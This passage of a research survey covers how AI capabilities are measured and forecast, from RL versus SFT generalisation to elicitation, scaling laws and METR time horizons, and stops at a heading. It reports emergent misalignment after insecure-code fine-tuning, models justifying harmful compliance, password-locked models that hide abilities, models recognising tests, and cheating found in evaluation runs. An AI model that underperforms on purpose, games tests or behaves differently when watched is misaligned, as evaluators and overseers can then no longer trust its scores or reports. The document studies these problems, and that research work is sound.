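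Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that RL usually trains on more material than SFT. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, RL used eight attempts at each maths problem, while ordinary SFT used one correct solution. RL raised the model's average on twelve general reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and ordinary SFT did worse. When they gave SFT as many attempts as RL, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it matched RL, and with the best mixture of sources it did better.

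However, 90% of that best mixture came from the model that had already been through RL. The result shows that a model can generalise well by imitation, but it doesn't show that developers could have skipped RL. SFT also doesn't always transfer, even with plenty of data. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, a model that imitated 100,000 correct proofs learned the training task but did not improve on others.

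### When behaviour carries over

Training can also change how a model behaves in situations far from the training data. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. Some of the models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers call *emergent misalignment*. On eight open-ended questions the researchers selected, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

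*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the assistant supplied the insecure code, and not only on the flaws in the code.

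The educational control also suggests why a metric from the training domain would have missed the problem. Both kinds of training teach a model to write insecure code, and a count of security flaws measures how well it has learned to do so. That count does not show whether the model will give hostile answers about other things. The behaviour could still be measured, since eight questions were enough to reveal it.

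Researchers have proposed different causes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* treats the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found patterns in a model's activations that correspond to different kinds of character. A "toxic persona" pattern controlled the effect most strongly. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment. Both accounts could be true if safety training normally suppresses such a character. The pattern might also serve as a warning sign, although the researchers found it by studying models they already knew were misaligned.

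Harmless training data can also weaken safety. After Ren and colleagues trained models on correct maths solutions with long reasoning, the models complied with harmful requests more often. Some justified complying in their reasoning, for example on the grounds that the request was "for educational purposes". Safety weakened much less when the solutions left out the long reasoning, so learning to reason at length seems to have mattered more than the maths.

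Cheng and colleagues found a similar decline on WildGuardTest, which checks whether a model refuses the right requests. Qwen's score fell from 74.0% to 24.5% after SFT on maths and to 66.3% after RL. The SFT figure is hard to interpret, because the SFT-trained model also scored 0.0% on HaluEval and had probably stopped giving usable answers to many kinds of question. Its maths score rose from 75.5% to 87.7%, so that score alone would not have revealed the decline.

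### Too many places to look

Testing for transfer is fairly easy once someone has chosen which subjects to train and test in, but choosing them is harder. With 20 subjects, there are 380 ways to train in one and test in another, not counting combinations of subjects.

The order of training also matters. Yang and colleagues found that a model scored 40.8% in science if it was trained on maths before science, but 25.4% if it was trained on science first. A developer who trains a model on several subjects would therefore have to test each order separately, and the differences between Qwen and Gemma suggest that the results might not hold for another model.

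Researchers also tend to test what they can score easily. Huan and colleagues used 12 benchmarks and Hu, Zhu and colleagues used 16, nearly all with answers that a program can check, so their results provide much less evidence about work that requires judgment. Emergent misalignment appeared in answers to open-ended questions, so more maths, coding and science benchmarks probably would not have revealed it.

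## Experiments on what standard tests fail to bring out

Even in a subject that researchers do test, the score depends on how they run the test. A model that solves 40 of 100 problems might solve more with a better prompt, a calculator, more attempts or some extra training. The score is therefore a lower bound on the model's capability, unless lucky guesses, leaked answers or cheating inflated it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes checks for both kinds of error. Before publishing a result, staff look for runs in which the model cheated and check whether it had enough tokens to finish.

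### What better testing adds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compared many ways of improving a trained model by their *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model trained with an amount of computation *C* reaches some score using a technique, and a model without the technique would need *C′* to reach the same score, the gain is *C′*/*C*. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20.

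| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
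| Training to follow instructions | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | unchanged |

Most techniques in the survey had gains above 5. The figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues took them from results published by others, and many are only minimums. They also apply to particular tests, as the last row shows.

Efforts to draw out a model's capabilities may add less once its developer has trained it well. METR (2024) tested GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, research and answering questions. The raw pretrained model succeeded on 5%, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, succeeded on 30%. METR then added better tools, new prompts and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, an increase that could be due to chance. The increase from 5% to 30% may be exaggerated,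 because METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model.

For more recent models, the best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, dating from May 2025 to March 2026, much larger token budgets than testers usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table gives average gains in percentage points, except for the HealthBench budget gain, which is in the test's own points. The last two columns overlap, so their gains can't be added together.

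| Benchmark | Usual budget | New budget | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
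| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two problems. With repeated submission, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points when the model was told after each attempt whether it was right, and 9.3 when it wasn't told. Someone who doesn't already know the answer can't give that feedback, although in programming a test suite often can.

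Even at these budgets, performance did not always level off. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, and on a set of 71 cybersecurity tasks, ten models were still improving at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. A small fixed budget may therefore understate a new model's capability more than an old one's, and make progress look slower than it is.

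### How much the harness matters

A harness can greatly affect a model's score, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a more ordinary case, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code.

Other tests found little difference between harnesses. METR (2026) measured time horizons with Claude Code and with OpenAI's Codex, and neither clearly beat METR's general-purpose harnesses. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models in three harnesses and found that the harness explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded.

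That percentage may make the effect sound smaller than it is. With two equal groups of runs, the gap between 45.9% and 55.4% would explain only about 0.9% of the variance, because most of the variance is between individual runs. If about half the runs succeed, 0.3% of the variance corresponds to a gap of about five percentage points between two harnesses.

The choice of harness also affects how efficiently a model solves tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one harness and 2.6 million with another. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models on a public leaderboard and found that changing the harness could, in the strongest cases, make the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. On one benchmark, the same change of harness helped some models and hurt others. Using one harness for every model treats them equally, but may not show the best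 each can do.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

None of these studies could measure how much capability the testers still missed, because nobody knew the full amount. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities they knew the models had. They trained language models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the result with the model's score when given the password.

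In their account, a prompt counts as bringing out a capability only if it does not supply that capability. To test whether a model can translate French words, a tester may ask it to act as a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary in the prompt.

The models wrote programs, solved maths problems, explained bugs in code and answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. On the first three tasks, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less information than a full solution. Fine-tuning on examples from one subject usually recovered performance in others too, even when each subject had its own password.

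Recovery was worse when the examples were poor. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own performance with the password, however many examples they saw. The models' explanations of bugs also fell short when they were trained on reference explanations, but the gap closed when they were trained on output from the strong model whose ability the researchers had hidden.

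Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which can be used when nobody can write good examples but someone can recognise a right answer. It recovered most of the model's ability in programming and explaining bugs if the model's visible answers were already good enough. It did worse in maths when the model was imitating another model that almost never solved a problem, because there were hardly any successes to reward. This failure is worrying because people can't write good examples of abilities that exceed human skill.

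The experiments provide little evidence about how well prompting brings out hidden abilities. The researchers did not consider their models a fair test of prompting because they had made no special effort to protect the abilities against clever prompts. They report that on MMLU, a few solved examples in the prompt were sometimes not enough to bring out the full ability, while fine-tuning usually was.

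A password is also an unusually simple reason for a model to do badly. The researchers had recently trained the strong behaviour into the models, which may have made it easier to recover than an ability picked up incidentally. In a toy version of the experiment, small networks that had learned to depend on the password from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock, but the amount was still small.

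### Bringing out an ability or teaching it

Greenblatt and colleagues knew their model had the ability before they fine-tuned it. With an ordinary model, the fine-tuning itself may have taught the skill, though this is less likely if changing very few parameters is enough to bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one.

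*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a measure of this in bits. The model predicts the answer to each training example before learning from it, and the researcher adds up −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right answer. The researcher then subtracts the total the finished model would get on the same examples.

Suppose the training set has 100 yes-or-no questions. One model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 on the first question and 0.99 on all the others, so its excess is about 1 bit. Another stays at 0.5 for 50 questions and then rises to 0.99, so its excess is about 49 bits. Both end up equally accurate, but the first probably needed only to find out what the questioner wanted. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, reports that a few bits from a single example can often bring out a large part of a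 model's best performance when the ability is already there. A small number of bits doesn't prove that the ability was already there, though, because a model could also learn a very simple new rule, such as "always answer yes", from one bit.

### Fine-tuning as an early sign

Half-trained image networks could draw a small blue circle before ordinary prompts could get them to do it. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar gap in language models to make forecasts. Fine-tuning on a task brought weaker models above chance than ordinary prompts did, and with more fine-tuning data, even weaker models scored above chance.

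They describe the score with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

- *L* is the model's pretraining loss.
- *E* is the loss at which the score starts to rise.
- *A* is the slope after that point, and *B* is the score before it.

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and fitted the curve *E* = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*. Here *E* is the loss at which a model starts to succeed after fine-tuning on *D* examples, and *k*, α and *C* are constants. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning. They checked this prediction against larger models in the same family, with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

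On all four tasks, the forecast fell within 0.1 of the true loss. The researchers then removed the later checkpoints and repeated the forecast to see how early they could have made it. On MMLU, the first model to beat chance had taken 4.3 times as much computation as the best model they needed for the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems; 2.3 on CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical; and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

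These are short leads, and the success criterion was generous. In a separate forecast for Meta's LLaMA 2 family, a drop in loss of about 0.15 corresponded to growth from 70 billion to 325 billion parameters, so an error of 0.1 in loss can mean a large error in model size, though less so for small models. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed even though an earlier one, from weaker models, had succeeded. The researchers also chose tasks that they already knew larger models could do. They made the LLaMA 2 forecast without knowing the outcome. It was for APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16% of problems, but no larger LLaMA 2 model exists to test the forecast.

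Even so, for these four tasks someone could have predicted the ability while ordinary scores were near chance, but only by picking the task in advance and collecting examples of it. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that is already present or speeds up its development, and they expect it to work less well for tasks that combine many skills.

### Models that recognise a test

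Testers usually assume that a model treats a test like any other request. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 89% of the time. The newest model in each company's family did best. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's traffic.

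A model may recognise a test when asked but not notice one unprompted, and it may notice one without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six models' activations differ between test prompts and ordinary ones, but this doesn't show that the models use the difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

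If a model does act differently when it recognises a test, the effect depends on what the test measures. On a test of skill, the score of a model that holds back is still a lower bound on its ability, but a looser one. A model that cheats can score above its real ability. A test of behaviour, such as whether a model follows its instructions honestly, may give no bound at all, because good conduct in a recognised test is weak evidence about conduct elsewhere. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

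Testers can look for other evidence that a score reflects what a model can do. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also turned up many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about how it made the model. Both kinds of evidence depend on access that most outside testers don't have.

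### Presence and absence

One genuine success shows that a model can do something under the stated conditions. A success after fine-tuning shows at least that anyone able to fine-tune the model in the same way could get the same result, whether or not the model had the skill before.

A failure shows only that these prompts, this budget and this fine-tuning did not bring out the ability; the model may still have it. How much a failure should reassure a developer deciding on a release depends on how often the same methods succeed when the ability is there. Suppose a tester initially thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability. If the methods would find the ability 95% of the time when it is there, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it to about 5%. If they would find it only half the time, the probability is still 33%.

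Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities are a way to estimate that success rate. So far they suggest it is high when testers have good examples to train the model on, and lower when the examples are weak or the model almost never succeeds by itself.

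## Comparisons across model sizes and the forecasts built on them

A developer can't test a larger model before building it, so any forecast of its abilities has to come from smaller models. In 2022, two papers reported that forecasts from smaller models work well for a larger model's loss but badly for many of its abilities.

### The jumps of 2022

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that loss falls smoothly as developers add computation, data and parameters, while particular skills can appear abruptly. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a single day. One example is the MMLU knowledge test, where guessing scores 25%. Every Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the model with 280 billion scored 60%. The comparison includes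 no models between those sizes, so it can't show where in that range scores rose or how steeply.

Wei and colleagues then collected 137 such cases, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). The table lists three, with training computation measured in arithmetic operations.

| Test | No better than chance | Well above chance |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | models with about 10²² operations or fewer | models with 3–5 × 10²³ |
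| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | smaller Gopher models | Gopher, 5 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | GPT-3 and Chinchilla, up to about 5 × 10²³ | PaLM, 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-3's developers suggested that it failed the Word in Context benchmark because of its architecture or the way it learned from text, and proposed trying a different design. Google's PaLM later succeeded with a design similar to GPT-3's and about eight times as much computation.

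The thresholds also varied between model families. GPT-3 began to do arithmetic at about 2 × 10²² operations, while LaMDA needed about 10²³. In one study, fine-tuning models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at around 100 billion. Another team soon got the technique to work in smaller models of a different design. A finding that an ability appears at 100 billion parameters therefore applies to one model family and one way of training it.

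### Loss as the measure of scale

Size is a poor guide to capability partly because a small model can compensate with more training text. Meta's LLaMA-13B, for example, beat GPT-3 on MMLU with a thirteenth of the parameters and less computation. Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore compared models by pretraining loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. They also trained 28 smaller models on different amounts of text.

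Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. Those four were MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese exam, along with the school maths problems in GSM8K and a Chinese translation of them. Because they form two pairs of similar tests, they are closer to two independent cases than four.

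A loss threshold would explain why the size threshold moves. With a fixed amount of training text, a model needs some minimum size to get its loss down to 2.2, but a smaller model can reach that loss if it trains on more text.

Du and colleagues tested whether all-or-nothing scoring had caused the flat stretch by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability assigned to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, adds up the squared errors in all four probabilities for a four-way question. It improved before the threshold but got no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving every option 25%.

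A model can improve its Brier score without getting more answers right. If it puts 70% on a random option in a four-option question and 10% on each of the others, its average score is 1.02. If it instead spreads its probability evenly, its score improves to 0.75, though its accuracy is still at chance. This weakens one result in the 2023 "mirage" paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in which LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, because some of that smooth improvement may have come from models becoming less overconfident.

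Du and colleagues' evidence is weaker for mathematics. They used continuous metrics only on the multiple-choice exams and marked GSM8K answers right or wrong, so errors that compound over a long answer could still explain the flat stretch in GSM8K scores.

Loss thresholds also appear in much smaller networks. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), networks of different sizes learned to continue a sequence they had seen earlier in their input. The larger networks gained each ability after fewer training examples, but nearly all the networks gained it at about the same loss. The exception was a model labelled "tiny", which in one test gained the ability at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

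A threshold of this kind is useful only after some model has crossed it. A developer who knows that MMLU scores start to rise at a loss of 2.2 can predict when another model trained in the same way will improve, but nobody could have found that figure from models that still scored at chance. The figure also doesn't apply to other developers' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits text into tokens.

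### Same size, different luck

Most comparisons train one model at each size, which hides the role of chance. A *random seed* is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained models with 200 seeds at each size.

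At many network sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As network size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common score jumped.

Suppose the chance of a successful run is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing model sizes. If a developer trains one model at each size, the most likely result (34%) is two failures followed by two successes. On a graph, this would look like a sharp threshold between the second and third sizes, even though the chance of success rose steadily.

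Averaging over seeds gives a smoother curve, but it can mislead in another way. If 30 runs in 100 score 90% and the rest score zero, the average is 27%, although no run scores near that. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found a range of sizes where average accuracy dropped as models grew because fewer runs succeeded, although the average among successful runs did not drop. Some of the tasks on which larger models seem to get worse before they improve may have a similar explanation.

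The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer, so strict scoring did not produce them.

A grammar experiment shows most clearly what separates the groups. Networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both of two rules: move the main auxiliary verb, which is correct, or move the first one. The rules give different results for a sentence such as "The dog that can bark will run", which the second rule turns into "Can the dog that bark will run?" Among six-layer networks of the same size, most scored 100% on such sentences and some scored 0%, because they had learned different rules.

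These experiments support a real threshold, but at a smaller size than the apparent jump. Networks with one layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, a smaller size than the one at which most runs succeeded. A researcher could therefore get an early sign of an ability by training many small models and looking at the best one. If 5% of runs succeed at some size, 60 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one success.

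Training a large language model 60 times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues simulated the effect of different random seeds. They took two Qwen2.5 models, reset the top layers at random in 80 different ways, and trained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, the copies of the half-billion-parameter model split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or above. All the copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better. A score near 0% on a four-option test means the model did not answer in the required form, so the two groups differed mostly in whether they had learned the format. The split is therefore weak evidence that full-size models differ by luck in what they know.

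### From a probability to a mark

Even if a developer could forecast the loss exactly and ignore luck, a forecast of a multiple-choice score could still fail. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a mark:

1. Take the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write next. The loss on that answer is minus the logarithm of this probability.
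2. Divide it by the total probability of all the listed options. This gives the right answer's share.
3. Mark the question right if this share is larger than that of every other option.

Using five model families, they measured how closely each quantity followed training computation on each question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles, the correlation for the logarithm in step 1 was above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. After step 2, it was that high on only about 40%, and step 3 reduced it further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

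The wrong options, which enter the calculation at step 2, cause the damage. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and each of three wrong answers 20%, it is scored as correct. If it puts the remaining 60% on one wrong answer, it is scored as incorrect. The table uses invented figures to show how the score can go up and down while the loss on the right answer steadily falls.

| Model | Probability of the right answer | Loss on it | Probabilities of the wrong options | Right answer's share | Mark |
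|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 3.9 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 40% | 1 |
| Medium | 0.10 | 2.3 | 0.15, 0.02, 0.02 | 34% | 0 |
| Large | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.10, 0.02, 0.02 | 68% | 1 |

The medium model has learned what a plausible answer looks like but gives a wrong one more probability than the right one. In the real data, wrong answers also tended to gain probability as models grew. Their probability could vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability on the right answer.

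Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging over a long test doesn't cancel out shifts in probability between wrong options, because such a shift matters only if one of those options competes with the right answer. Forecasting the score would then require forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, which they suggest as future work.

They also found that the Brier score was about as hard to predict as the right answer's share. A metric can therefore remove a jump from a graph, as the Brier score did for LaMDA, and still be a poor basis for forecasts. This explanation covers only multiple-choice tests, not programming or mathematics problems where the model writes its own answer.

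### The record of forecasts

Forecasts of loss have a good record. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company fitted the curve

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

to smaller models trained with up to 10,000 times less computation. Here *L* is the final loss, *C* is the training computation, *c* is the loss that no amount of computation removes, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run, and it was very accurate. OpenAI also correctly forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of the HumanEval programming problems, using models with up to 1,000 times less computation, but said that certain abilities remained hard to predict.

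Forecasts of loss also work outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) forecast the loss of five particle-physics models that used up to 113 times as much computation as any model used to fit the forecast. The largest error was 0.66%.

Task scores are harder to forecast than loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of the tasks (39%), scores followed a simple curve as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to extrapolate.

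That 39% partly reflects which models the study included. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second project. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the first set of models but followed a clean curve in the second. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first set but not in the second, because the second set's models covered a narrower range of loss, too narrow to show one.

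Forecasters can also draw opposite conclusions from the same models and task, depending on which text they use to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another when researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

Forecasts seem to be more accurate when one team varies only scale. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work by Krajewski and colleagues in which accuracy in controlled training runs often followed a simple power law.

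### Forecasting one score from others

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, without training any models themselves. They found that three numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. The first, a measure of general capability similar to the Epoch Capabilities Index, accounted for nearly 80%. Within a family, it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation, but families differed in how much computation they needed to reach the same level.

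They then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score on a new task from its three numbers. They fitted it only to the weaker models and checked it on the stronger ones. For four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, the curve predicted the stronger models' scores well, and much better than training computation did. Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024. Four months later they tested them on 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions held up.

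This is good evidence that forecasters could have predicted these four abilities from weaker models. The forecasts that failed in 2022 extrapolated from the task's own scores in a handful of models.

The result has two important limits. Some of the weaker models already scored slightly above chance, so the method might fail where every existing model is guessing. The curve also predicts the stronger model's score from its other benchmark scores, so that model must already exist. A forecast for an unbuilt model would first have to estimate the three input numbers from planned computation, which adds error.

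Ruan and colleagues also used weaker models' results to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. The predictions were close, but the test was small because the researchers held out only the top models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, across two agent benchmarks. Programming scores contributed heavily to both predictions.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) forecasts the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds, and reports that the choice of *k* affects how predictable the score is. As with PassUntil, more attempts can reveal progress that a single attempt would usually miss.

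*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network trained on the histories of open models. The network predicts the rest of a model's accuracy curve from its accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens. On 66 tasks the average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for fitted logistic curves, and the method also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

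That is a clear improvement for ordinary forecasting, but an average over many tasks can hide a large error on one of them. If a method was off by one percentage point on 65 tasks and failed to predict a 60-point jump on a 66th, its average error would be only 1.9 points. Someone worried about abilities that appear suddenly needs to know the largest errors and whether they fell on tasks where earlier scores were flat.

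### What released models can't separate

Much of this evidence comes from models that companies built for other purposes. When one of them beats a smaller model, it usually also differs in training text and methods, and it is often newer. *Prescriptive Scaling* cites work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues on how training models on the tested task can make their scores look more predictable while mixing in effects of release date. A jump between two released models may thus come from a change in the data that coincided with a change in size.

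Companies also release models in few sizes, which can make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose that success on a task follows a smooth S-curve and rises from 0.2% to 5%, 50% and 95% with each tenfold increase in computation. Someone with all four models would see a steep but continuous climb, while someone with only the second and fourth would see a jump from 5% to 95%. Ruan and colleagues make the same point about the original evidence, in which a family often had about five models spread over several orders of magnitude. A gap between points could reflect either a smooth curve or a real break, and researchers can distinguish them only by testing more models in between.

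Every forecast described here also began with a task someone had already chosen. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for that one use. Players found that with the right inputs they could get the game to discuss any topic, which gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do. The makers could not have learned this from a forecast of the model's skill at fantasy stories, even a perfect one.

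## Tests of long tasks and what happens when models outgrow them

METR ranks many tasks by how long they take a person and looks for the length at which a model starts to fail, rather than forecasting one task at a time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. By May 2026 the best models had nearly outgrown the test, and METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

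### Timing people and fitting a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon. They timed people with relevant expertise on tasks that took from seconds to many hours, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR, the people it hires have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who finish it. If two people take 2 hours and 8 hours, the task counts as 4 hours long, while the ordinary average would be 5. If nobody has finished a task, METR estimates its length.

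The model then tries each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR describes the results with this curve:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

- *p* is the model's chance of completing a task.
- *t* is the task's length in human working time.
- *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
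- σ is the logistic function, the S-shaped curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index also uses.

When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and *p* is 50%. For each model, METR finds the values of *h* and β that make the model's passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

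The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, and the logistic function reaches 0.8 when its input is log 4. So β(log *h* − log *t*) = log 4, which rearranges to

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.099, so the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes. The curve predicts these success rates for the same model:

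| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 71 minutes | 80% |
| 6 hours | 60% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 100 hours | 22% |

With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ a lot in reliability.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. The model usually needs less time, since METR reports that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being even on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, it found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

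### When the upper bound comes loose

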